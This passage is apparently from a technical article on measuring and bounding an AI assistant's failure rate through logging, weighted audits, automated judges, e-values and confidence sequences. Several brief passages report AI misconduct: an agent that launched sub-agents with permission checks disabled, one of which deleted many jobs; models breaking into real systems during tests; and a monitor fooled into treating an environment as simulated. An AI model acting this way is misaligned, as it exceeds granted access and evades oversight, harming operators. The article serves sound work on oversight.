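Interactions can be missing from a log for reasons related to risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models, describes one such case. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

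If 1,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 interactions are never logged, all of them could be failures, which would be enough to reach the limit of 1 in 1,000. The developer should compare the number of log entries with an independent count, such as the number of requests the servers answered. The developer should then either count any missing interactions as failures or exclude them from the scope of the claim.

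Each entry needs the time, the model version, the system prompt and safeguards in force, the full text, and any automatic flags or scores. It also needs the audit probability, whether the random draw selected the interaction, and the label if there is one. The probability needs to be stored even when the sampling rule is written down elsewhere, because somebody may have changed the rule or updated the classifier it relies on. If the true probability was 0.5% and the developer later assumes 1%, the estimate for that traffic will be half what it should be.

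### Weighting the audited interactions

A developer has good reason to audit suspicious interactions more often than others. Inverse-probability weighting keeps this from biasing the estimate by letting each audited interaction also represent similar unaudited ones. This weighting takes four steps.

1. The developer assigns interaction t an audit probability π_t, which may depend on anything recorded so far, including the text of the interaction and any flags on it.
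2. A random draw selects the interaction with that probability. A_t is 1 if the draw selects it and 0 otherwise.
3. A reviewer labels each selected interaction. Y_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe interaction.
4. The developer adds up A_t Y_t / π_t over the whole log.

A failure contributes 1/π_t to the sum with probability π_t and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is π_t × 1/π_t = 1. A safe interaction always contributes 0. The sum therefore equals the true number of failures on average, wherever they occur. This holds even if the developer raises the audit probabilities after a day with many failures, because a new random draw decides whether to audit each interaction. Given everything that came before, the expected change in the gap between the estimate and the true count is zero at each interaction.

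The method fails if the choice of what to label depends on the outcome in some way the log doesn't capture. A model may read the answer and set a high probability of labelling it, since a random draw still makes the decision. But if a reviewer skips a selected transcript because it is long or upsetting, its probability of being labelled becomes unknown. Difficult cases probably also take longer to review, so the developer should not count an interaction as safe while its audit is pending. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends its guarantee to audits that come back late.

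Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 interactions. The developer audits flagged interactions with probability 50% and the rest with probability 1%.

| Group | Interactions | Audited | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 9,900 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The estimate is 300 failures, or 0.3 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The two failures that the filter missed account for 200 of the 300. A developer who looked only at flagged interactions would estimate 100 failures and would not learn that the filter catches only about one failure in three.

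Averaging all the audits without weights gives the opposite error, an overestimate. Reviewers found 52 failures in 14,900 audits, or 3.5 per 1,000, which is nearly twelve times the weighted estimate and well over the limit. More audits under the same rule would not help, since such an average can converge to the wrong value, as Ao and colleagues prove.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. If there are 200 unflagged failures, a 1% audit finds two of them on average. About 14% of the time it finds none, which would lower the total estimate to about 100. About 5% of the time it finds five or more, which would raise the total to 600 or higher. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 141 failures, and nearly all of it comes from the unflagged group. An upper bound on the risk has to allow for this sampling error.

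### Where to spend the audits

Weighting cannot correct for interactions that have zero probability of being audited, because their failures never enter the weighted sum. Ao and colleagues therefore require a minimum audit probability above zero for every interaction, including those that look harmless. They compare this to service teams' existing routine reviews of apparently easy cases.

Very low sampling probabilities are permissible but produce very large weights. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic's automatic monitors sampled its internal traffic. One monitor covered all of the reasoning from common agent tools, and another covered 25% of the consequential actions that coding agents took. The second monitor also covered 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and 0.02% of everything else, though coverage at the 0.02% rate was inconsistent. Each failure found would count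 as 500 failures at the 0.2% rate and as 5,000 at the 0.02% rate. Where coverage is inconsistent, the true probability is unknown, so the correct weight is unknown too.

According to the same post, all the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. About 1,500 incidents would have to occur in that traffic for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling at that rate can measure common behaviour but is poorly suited to finding rare harm.

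Auditing half of the flagged interactions does little to improve the assistant's estimate. If the developer spread the same 14,900 audits evenly over all traffic, at a rate of 1.49%, the standard error would still be about 141. The 5,000 audits of flagged interactions reduce a source of error that was already small, and leave fewer audits for the unflagged interactions, which contribute more error. They are still useful for finding failures to fix.

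For a given number of audits, the standard error is smallest when each group's audit probability is roughly proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Here that means auditing about 10% of flagged interactions and 1.4% of the rest, which lowers the standard error to about 122. The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance but can estimate them from early audits and adjust the probabilities, as long as none falls below the floor.

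This rule, called Neyman allocation, would let the developer match the precision of the even audit with about a quarter fewer audits. Ao and colleagues report larger savings in the March 2026 version of their paper. In simulations, a similar rule cut total cost by 48–50% compared with uniform auditing, and on a support-ticket task their full method chose the best model in 40 of 40 trials with about 90% lower audit cost. But they were choosing the best of several systems, where a method can stop as soon as one is clearly ahead. The developer has to measure a small rate accurately, and most of the uncertainty comes from unflagged failures.

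### Adding an automatic judge

A language model judge can grade every interaction for far less than a person can. Ao and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. They prove that a developer can't reliably pick the best system from the judge's scores alone. For any selection rule, there are two situations in which the judge gives identical scores but the best system differs, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The same reasoning applies to estimating a failure rate, because without human checks the same scores could come from a safe assistant graded harshly or a dangerous one graded leniently.

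Their solution is to use the judge for a first estimate and human audits to correct it. With F_t as the judge's score for interaction t, the estimated failure rate over n interactions is

(1/n) × sum of F_t + (1/n) × sum of (A_t / π_t)(Y_t − F_t).

The residual is the difference Y_t − F_t. It is 1 when a yes-or-no judge misses a failure, −1 when the judge raises a false alarm, and 0 when the judge is right. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, because the audits measure the judge's mistakes.

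The assistant's filter can serve as the judge, with a score of 1 for flagged interactions and 0 for the others. The first estimate is then 10,000 failures. Reviewers audited 5,000 of the flagged cases and found 4,950 false alarms. Each false alarm has a weight of 2, so together they subtract 9,900. The two failures that the filter missed each have a weight of 100, so they add 200. The corrected estimate is 10,000 − 9,900 + 200 = 300, the same as before.

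Whether a judge improves precision depends on how many mistakes it makes. Suppose there are 300 failures and every interaction has the same 1% chance of a human audit. Without a judge, the standard error of the estimated number of failures is about 172. A good judge that catches 280 of the failures and raises 100 false alarms reduces it to about 109, roughly the same as doing two and a half times as many human audits without a judge. The filter, with 9,900 false alarms and 200 misses, increases it to about 1,000.

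In a uniform audit, a yes-or-no judge therefore helps only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are failures. This is hard to achieve when failures are rare. Here, a judge that is wrong once in 1,000 interactions already makes more than three times as many mistakes as there are failures. Ao and colleagues allow the developer to replace the raw score with a prediction fitted to earlier audits, so that a flag that is right 1% of the time would count as 0.01 of a failure instead of a whole one. In this example, the replacement stops the judge from making the audit worse but does not make the judge useful.

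The floor on audit probabilities also affects the bound that Ao and colleagues derive. If no audit probability is below p, each weighted residual lies between −1/p and 1/p. The bound has to hold for any data in that range, so its width grows in proportion to 1/p. Cutting the floor from 10% to 1% makes the bound roughly ten times wider, and the developer would need about 100 times as many interactions to restore the original width. With a 1% floor and 1,000,000 interactions, the correction alone has a margin of more than 60 percentage points on each side. That is too wide to check a limit of 0.1%, so the assistant's developer needs a bound that is tighter when few residuals are nonzero.

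### Errors in the labels

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise a share s of real failures and wrongly label a share f of safe interactions as failures, the measured rate is s × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. Suppose p is 0.3 per 1,000 and reviewers catch every failure but mislabel 1 in 1,000 safe interactions. The measured rate is then about 1.3 per 1,000, and the assistant appears to exceed its limit.

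False alarms make the system look worse than it is, but a more experienced reviewer can correct them by checking all 52 reported failures in an afternoon. Missed failures are more serious for a safety claim. They are mixed in with the 14,848 answers labelled safe, and each one in the unflagged group lowers the estimated number of failures by 100.

The developer can have a second person relabel a random sample of the answers labelled "safe" without seeing the first label, and can mix known failures into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch all 50 of 50 planted failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 94% of failures of that kind. Dividing the estimate by 0.94 raises it from 300 to about 319. The planted failures have to resemble the ones reviewers might miss, because blatant examples would overstate how many failures the reviewers catch.

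### When a model searches the whole log

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a much larger logging failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. A count of recorded flags for those eleven months would therefore have been zero regardless of what people asked.

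Anthropic could still search the transcripts it had retained. It ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

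A search of every transcript has no sampling error, because each transcript has an audit probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. The result depends on the sensitivity of the model that reads the transcripts, which is the share of real failures it flags. If the model catches each failure independently with probability 0.9, it has a 1% chance of missing both of two failures, so an empty result is good evidence that there were fewer than two. At 95% confidence, an empty result rules out only five or more failures if the sensitivity is 0.5, and only 29 or more if it is 0.1.

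Human audits of the unflagged transcripts can't rule out a large number of missed failures at this scale. If reviewers read 10,000 of them at random and found no failures, as many as 40,000 could still remain among 133 million exchanges. Testing the model on known cases is more practical. The red-teaming transcripts could serve this purpose if someone knows how many contained harmful requests and can work out what share the model flagged. Real attackers may disguise their requests more carefully than testers do, which would make the model's sensitivity in deployment lower than the test suggests.

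Anthropic (2026) had a similar problem when it investigated cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked when assembling those 141,000. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

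Finding four out of four known incidents is weak evidence of sensitivity, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which a test by Anthropic gives reason to doubt. Anthropic ran newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor with this weakness could miss every incident of the same kind. The known cases used to test a searching model should therefore include some in which the system under review gives a plausible, innocent explanation for its actions.

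## Testing a risk limit with e-values

Once reviewers have labelled a stream of interactions, the developer can test the risk limit by tracking the winnings and losses of a hypothetical gambler who bets that the assistant will behave well. A large profit is evidence that the risk dropped below the limit.

### The bet

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before interaction t, the gambler chooses a stake b_t using only the history. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by

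1 + b_t(p0 − Y_t),

where Y_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe interaction. A safe interaction raises the wealth slightly, by a factor of 1 + b_t p0. A failure cuts it much more sharply, by a factor of 1 − b_t(1 − p0). The stake must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − p0), because a larger one could leave the gambler in debt.

The null hypothesis is that the conditional risk p_t is at least p0 at every interaction. Given the history, Y_t has mean p_t, so the multiplier has mean 1 + b_t(p0 − p_t). Under the null hypothesis, this mean is at most 1 for any permitted stake, so the wealth is a supermartingale.

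This calculation doesn't require a constant failure rate or independent interactions. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) studies bets of this form for any outcome between 0 and 1, so the method also works for graded harm scores. The paper shows that the bet stays fair even if an adversary sees each stake before choosing the distribution of the next outcome, as long as that distribution has the mean being tested.

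The gambler's wealth at the end is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expectation is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The running wealth is an e-process, so it keeps this property whenever the gambler stops. Researchers have begun to use e-processes on language models. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to certify a fixed model's risk while the evaluation is still running, and *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses them to bet against the hypothesis that a model is unsafe.

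### Why a wealth of 20 gives a 5% error rate

Suppose the hypothesis is true and the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. The wealth is still a supermartingale, so its expected value after n interactions is at most 1. The wealth is at least 20 if the gambler has stopped by then, and is never negative otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least 20 times the probability that the gambler has stopped, so that probability is at most 1/20. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1/20. The same argument with 1/α in place of 20 proves Ville's inequality, which says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

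The developer can therefore certify the assistant when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of false certification. The test is anytime-valid, meaning this error rate holds however often the developer checks the results and whenever they stop. Later failures do not undo the guarantee, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth the gambler ever reaches. The developer should still report them, because they may mean the risk has risen.

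With the largest stake, the gambler risks everything on every interaction. Each safe outcome multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999, so the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 consecutive safe interactions, the same number that the fixed-sample test requires. No valid 5% test can certify sooner, because a system exactly at the limit has more than a 5% chance of getting through a shorter run without a failure. But a single failure leaves the gambler with nothing, and the test can then never certify the system.

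A gambler who bets half the largest stake can recover from a failure. Without failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 5,987 interactions. Each failure halves it, and the gambler needs about 1,385 more safe interactions to make up the loss. A system exactly at the limit has almost exactly a 5% chance of passing this test, even if the developer never stops counting. A system that fails twice per 1,000 interactions has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of passing, whereas it was certain to pass eventually when the developer restarted the count after each failure.

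If reviewers audit interactions uniformly at random, the gambler can stake nothing on the ones they skip. If they audit flagged interactions more often, the weighted outcome A_t Y_t / π_t replaces Y_t. With a minimum audit probability of 1%, a single failure can count as 100, so the largest permitted stake falls to about 0.01. The e-value then takes about 300,000 interactions to reach 20, with no failures among the audited ones. If nearly all of these interactions had the minimum audit probability, reviewers would read about 3,000 of them.

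A more elaborate bet would not help. Clerico (2026) proves in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* that, for hypotheses about conditional averages, a product of simple bets like this one can replace any e-process and will reach the threshold no later, whatever the outcomes. Every anytime-valid test amounts to waiting for some e-process to cross a threshold, so the developer only has to choose the stakes.

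### Choosing the stakes

The largest stake gives the highest expected wealth if the assistant is safer than the limit, but the gambler still goes broke at the first failure. A better goal is to maximise the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, an idea that goes back to the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly. If the true failure rate is a constant p, the best share of wealth to risk is 1 − p/p0, and the average growth per interaction is

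p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average time to reach a threshold is roughly the threshold's logarithm divided by this growth rate. For the assistant, this gives the following numbers.

| True failures per 1,000 | Best share to risk | Average interactions to reach 20, best share | Average interactions to reach 20, half the wealth |
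|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2,995 | 5,987 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 4,470 | 6,950 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8,840 | 10,250 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19,500 | 19,500 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 139,000 | reaches 20 only about 40% of the time |

Certifying an assistant that only just meets its limit therefore takes a lot of data. A gambler who stakes half the wealth on each bet loses money in the long run if the true rate is above about 0.72 per 1,000, even when the assistant is within the limit. A poor choice of stake can prevent a safe assistant from ever passing, though it can't raise the rate of false certification.

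The developer doesn't know the true failure rate but can learn about it along the way. Before each interaction, the gambler bets the share of wealth that would have earned the most on the interactions so far. Ramdas and Wang suggest capping this share at one half when there is no better information, so the gambler bets half the wealth until the first failure. If that failure comes at interaction 500, the observed rate is above the limit and the gambler stops betting. If there are no more failures, the gambler resumes betting after interaction 1,000 and is back at the cap by interaction 2,000.

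Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive a quicker formula for an approximately optimal stake, but without a cap it works poorly for rare failures because it assumes that no single outcome changes the wealth by much. After a long record of 0.5 failures per 1,000, the formula gives a stake of about 99.9% of the wealth, although the best stake is 50%. The next failure would then wipe out nearly all the wealth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas include a cap, which the assistant's developer should set well below 100%.

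Another solution is to divide the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom always risks a fixed share of their own wealth, and to add up what they have. The total is a valid e-process because an average of supermartingales is a supermartingale. With the money spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 100%, the total reaches 20 after about 4,500 interactions if there are no failures, about 6,850 if there is one, and about 8,850 if there are two. A gambler who always risks half the wealth needs about 5,990, 7,370 and 8,760. Spreading the money therefore takes about 1,500 fewer interactions if the assistant has no failures, and only about 90 more if it has two.

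### What a rejection means when the risk drifts

When the wealth reaches 20, the developer rejects the hypothesis that the risk was never below the limit. If the risk is constant, the developer can conclude that it is below the limit. If the risk changes over time, the developer can conclude only that it was below the limit at some point, not that the average risk was below it.

Suppose the assistant fails 3 times per 1,000 interactions on weekdays, when people use it for difficult work, and 0.1 times per 1,000 at weekends. With equal traffic every day, the average is about 2.2 per 1,000, more than twice the limit. A gambler who notices the pattern risks 90% of the wealth at weekends and nothing on weekdays, which is allowed because the history includes the date. On average, the wealth reaches 20 after about 4,470 weekend interactions. The rejection is correct, since the weekend risk is below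 the limit, but a safety case that used it to support a claim about all users would be badly wrong.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) discusses the same problem when comparing weather or sports forecasters. Its strong null is that the first forecaster is no better than the second at any step, and its weak null is that the first is no better on average. A powerful test will reject the strong null even if the first forecaster is generally worse and only occasionally better, which the paper calls a potentially "confusing conclusion".

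For yes-or-no outcomes, the developer can avoid the problem by always betting the same share of its wealth. For a given average risk, the product of the expected multipliers is largest when the risk is the same at every interaction, so drift can't create a false profit. In the example, a gambler who bet the same share every day would lose money. The same is true of wealth divided in advance among fixed shares. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) proves a similar result for data whose extremes are no more common than under a bell curve, and warns that the result does not extend as easily to adaptive stakes. A developer who expects drift should probably prefer fixed shares, which also give running upper bounds on the average risk.

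### Combining several studies

The developer can multiply e-values from successive studies. If a pre-release study ended with a wealth of 4, the deployment study can start from 4 and has to multiply it by only 5 to reach 20. The developer may use the first study's results to decide whether to run the second and how to size and design it, provided that the second e-value has an expectation of at most 1 given everything that happened in the first study.

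The product must include the studies with disappointing results too. If a developer drops a study that ended at 0.2 and starts again at 1, the product will be five times too large. The studies should also test the same hypothesis about the same system. If each covers a different version, a large product shows only that at least one version was below the limit at some point.

Multiplying two e-values is wrong when they use overlapping data. Suppose two teams analyse the same interactions in the same way, and under the hypothesis both get 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise get 0. Each result is a valid e-value, but the product is 400 with probability 1/20, so its expectation is 20. The average is always valid because its expectation doesn't depend on how the results are related. If two teams with overlapping samples obtain 30 and 6, their average is 18, just short of the threshold. The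 developer can give one team more weight, but must choose the weights before seeing the results. Ramdas and Wang prove that, when the combined result is above 1, no method that treats all the e-values alike and works under every kind of dependence can improve on the plain average.

### Wald's test and planned interim looks

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates, such as the limit of 1 per 1,000 and a target of 0.5 per 1,000. After each interaction, the developer calculates how many times more likely the record is at the target rate than at the limit. This ratio equals the wealth of a gambler who always risks half their wealth. In a cautious version of the test, the developer certifies the system when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20. The lower threshold keeps the developer from testing a bad system indefinitely, and it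 limits the chance of rejecting a system that fails at the target rate to 5%.

A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 31,400 interactions and allows at most 22 failures. Wald's test needs about 18,000 on average if the assistant is at the target. Ramdas and Wang report a similar saving for a test of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The test took about 138 tosses on average if the coin was fair and 139 if it was biased, compared with 280 for the best fixed-sample test. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the test took about 235 tosses, so the saving was smaller.

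Wald's guarantee covers one stopping rule, chosen in advance. An e-process lets the developer stop for any reason and continue later, but this flexibility can reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Clinical trials often use a group-sequential design instead, which fixes a schedule of interim looks and sets stricter thresholds to account for them. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial with two treatment groups and 20 equally spaced looks. The group-sequential design detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the e-process. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had more power.

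The better choice for a deployed system therefore depends on how people use the data. If a safety board meets on four fixed dates and nobody acts on the results in between, a group-sequential design will probably certify a safe system more often. If engineers watch a live dashboard and can pause the system at any moment, the e-process is the more natural choice.

### Claims that a capability is absent

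Evaluators face the same problem when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. One success shows that the model has the capability, but repeated failures only limit how often it might succeed. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, 2026) treats this as a test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. It finds that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability ran too few trials to support their accompanying policy claims. For instance, 300 trials without a success rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, so they can't support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

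Their version of Wald's test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This is close to the saving in the assistant example, where 18,000 interactions replace 31,400. But evaluators can't expect this saving in every design. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, no valid test can show that the success rate is below the threshold in fewer than 2,995 trials, even if none succeeds. The test can therefore save trials only when it replaces a larger fixed design that allows for some successes.

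Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by ten, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 200 and the shortest clean run from 2,995 to 5,296 trials. An evaluator who reports whichever capabilities pass needs such a correction. It is unnecessary if the claim requires all ten to pass, because any capability above its threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a false claim has at most that chance of being accepted.

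The paper assumes independent trials, which is reasonable when evaluators reset the model and draw a fresh task each time. Deployment data are rarely independent, but Wald's ratio still limits false certification to 5% because it is the wealth from a fixed bet. However, the expected saving in trials is no longer guaranteed, and a result below the threshold describes the average risk during the test instead of a fixed property of the model.

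## Running upper bounds on risk

In a test against a limit of 1 in 1,000, either the assistant passes or the developer needs more data. Most readers of a safety case also want to know how high the risk could still be, with the figure updated as interactions accumulate. A confidence sequence provides this through a series of intervals, one after each interaction, that all contain their targets at once with the stated probability. A safety claim needs only the upper ends of these intervals, which form a running upper bound on the risk.

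An ordinary 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its target at any one sample size chosen in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in the series, one at each sample size, contain their targets (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026). Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at any random time, however the analyst picks it. A developer may therefore look back over a year of bounds and quote the one from 3 May, as long as the claim concerns the risk up to 3 May.

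### Turning tests into a bound

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build a confidence sequence by running many tests in parallel. For each candidate failure rate m between 0 and 1, a separate gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the true rate is below m. When that gambler's wealth reaches 20, the developer rules out m. The rates not yet ruled out after n interactions form the confidence set, and the largest is the upper bound.

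The procedure makes an error only if it rules out the true rate. Ville's inequality gives the gambler betting against the true rate at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer needs no correction for running infinitely many tests. Suppose every gambler risks everything on each interaction, and the assistant completes 10,000 interactions without a failure. The wealth of the gambler for m is then 1/(1 − m)^10,000, which is at least 20 for every m above about 0.0003, so the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000.

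This argument works only if there is a single true rate that can stay on the list. If the conditional risk drifts, no such rate exists, and a gambler who bets only during quiet weekends can strike off rates well below the average risk. The assistant's developer wants to bound that average, (p_1 + … + p_n)/n, and can do so with a different running quantity.

### The bound for a clean record

Let M_n equal exp(p_1 + … + p_n) if the first n interactions were all safe, and 0 otherwise. The history before interaction n determines its failure probability, p_n. A safe interaction multiplies M by exp(p_n), and a failure sets M to 0. The expected multiplier is therefore (1 − p_n)exp(p_n), which is at most 1 because 1 − p_n ≤ exp(−p_n).

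M is thus a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. During a clean run, M reaches 20 exactly when the sum of the conditional risks reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. So, with 95% probability, at every n that the assistant reaches without a failure,

average conditional risk so far ≤ 3.0/n.

Statisticians call this formula the rule of three when interactions are independent and the failure rate is constant. The derivation above requires neither assumption, so each p_t may depend on everything that happened before, including patches, routing decisions and users' reactions to earlier answers.

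Even with the additional freedom, the bound falls below 1 in 1,000 after 2,996 clean interactions, only one more than the planned test of independent interactions requires. Repeated looks do not make passing by luck more likely here, because an assistant that is clean after 5,000 interactions was also clean after 2,996.

The bound limits the average risk per interaction but doesn't show how the risk was distributed. After 10,000 clean interactions, the upper bound on the average is 3 in 10,000. That is compatible with a risk of 3 in 1,000 during one stretch of 1,000 interactions and almost none during the other 9,000.

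The total is also random. *DéjàVu* (2026), a paper on consensus algorithms, uses the same kind of sum and notes that its terms may depend on earlier outcomes. If the developer repeated the whole deployment, both the record and the total would be different. The 95% is how often the bound would be at least as high as the total from the same repetition.

### Allowing for failures

After the first failure, M stays at 0 and gives no bound on later interactions. The developer can keep the count going by using a quantity that shrinks at each failure instead of vanishing. This requires a constant c above 0, which the developer must choose before the count begins. With S as the number of failures so far, the new quantity is

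exp((1 − exp(−c)) × (p_1 + … + p_n) − cS).

To find its expected multiplier at interaction t, let x = (1 − exp(−c))p_t. The average of exp(−cY_t), where Y_t is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, is 1 − x. The expected multiplier is therefore (1 − x)exp(x), which again is at most 1. Applying Ville's inequality and rearranging gives, with 95% probability at every n,

average conditional risk so far ≤ (cS + 3.0) / (n(1 − exp(−c))).

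This is a variant of a standard tool. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves the version with a positive constant in place of −c. That version limits how many events can occur when their probabilities are small. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contains a general lemma that covers both versions.

With c = 1 and 10,000 interactions, the bound is about 4.7 in 10,000 with no failures, 7.9 with two and 9.5 with three, all within the limit. With four failures it is 11.1, which is over the limit, although a single planned test of the same size would pass an assistant with four failures.

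The constant c plays the same role as the gambler's stake. For rare failures, c = 1 gives almost the same bound as a gambler who always risks 63% of the wealth (1 − exp(−1) is 0.63), and c = 0.69 corresponds to risking half. A larger c makes the upper bound smaller when there are no failures but increases it more with each failure. The table shows the upper bound on the total p_1 + … + p_n, which the developer divides by n to bound the average. The last column averages the running quantity over all stakes from 0 to 100% of the wealth, which is like dividing the starting wealth evenly among the gamblers.

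| Failures | One planned look, independent interactions | c = 1 | c = 2 | Average over all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 118 | 163 | 235 | 134 |

A developer who picks the smallest number in a row after seeing the failures loses the guarantee, because each column has its own 5% chance of error. The average over all shares is valid for any number of failures, but is slightly higher than the best column when failures are few.

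With a fixed c, the bound also doesn't converge to the observed failure rate as the count grows. For c = 1, it approaches 1.58 times that rate. If an assistant fails more than about 0.63 times per 1,000 interactions, the developer could then never show that it meets the limit, however long they waited. Howard and colleagues describe the same problem for all bounds of this linear kind. They address it by averaging over many constants, which is why the last column is much lower than the columns for c = 1 and c = 2 at 100 failures.

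### Audits and imperfect detectors

Reviewers usually read only a sample, so the developer observes a failure only if someone audits that interaction. If reviewers audit each interaction with probability 1%, the chance of finding a failure at interaction t is 0.01 × p_t. The argument for a clean record then bounds the sum of these probabilities by 3.0. If reviewers audit a random 1% of a million interactions and find no failures, the total risk is therefore at most 300, and the average risk per interaction is at most 3 in 10,000.

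This is the same bound that 10,000 fully labelled interactions would give, and reviewers read about 10,000 interactions in either case, but the audit covers all one million. Labelling all one million and finding no failures would give a tighter bound of 3 in a million. The audit bound is still far tighter than the one Ao and colleagues derived for weighted audits, which does not tighten when failures are rare.

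The result also holds for the number of failures in the log. If an analyst treats the outcomes as part of the history and only the audit draws as random, each p_t is either 0 or 1, and the same calculation shows that the log contains at most 300 failures.

The developer can use different audit rates for different groups by bounding each group separately and dividing the permitted 5% error between them. In the earlier example, reviewers found 50 failures in a 50% audit of flagged interactions and two in a 1% audit of the rest, which gave an estimate of 300 failures among a million interactions. Suppose the developer had chosen c = 0.5 for the flagged group, c = 1 for the others and an error of 2.5% for each. The bounds are then 146 and 900, which total 1,046, just above the limit of 1,000.

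Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged interactions, so they should get most of the permitted error. With 4.5% for the unflagged interactions and 0.5% for the flagged ones, the bounds are 807 and 154, for a total of 961, or 0.96 per 1,000. The assistant passes, but only if the developer chose this division before seeing the results.

An automatic detector or a fallible reviewer can be treated in the same way. If a detector catches a failure with probability at least s, whatever the history, then the chance of a detection at interaction t is at least s × p_t. When it has detected nothing,

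average conditional risk so far ≤ 3.0/(sn).

If a detector with a sensitivity of at least 90% monitors 10,000 interactions and finds no failures, the bound is 3.3 in 10,000. If it finds failures, the developer divides the bound for c by the sensitivity, s. False alarms that nobody removes count towards S, which raises the bound but does not invalidate it.

The minimum sensitivity has to hold for every interaction, so a detector that catches 99% of familiar failures but none of a new type has a minimum sensitivity of zero once users discover that type.

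The sensitivity is usually also an estimate, with its own error. In the earlier test, reviewers caught all 50 planted failures, so the developer could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 94%. If the developer then used that figure in a 95% bound on risk, the two steps together could have up to a 10% chance of error. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each step keeps the total to 5%. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 92.9%, and a 1% audit of a million interactions that finds no failures gives a risk bound of 4.0 in 10,000 instead of 3.0.

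### General constructions and their widths

The bounds above are for yes-or-no outcomes. A developer who grades harm on a scale from 0 to 1 needs a more general construction, and the main ones differ in which quantity they bound and how tightly they bound it.

Howard and colleagues target the running average of the conditional means, so their sequences remain valid when the mean drifts. Their simplest sequences rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each outcome lies in a known range. For outcomes between 0 and 1, one version has a margin on each side of

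sqrt((v + ρ) ln((v + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n,

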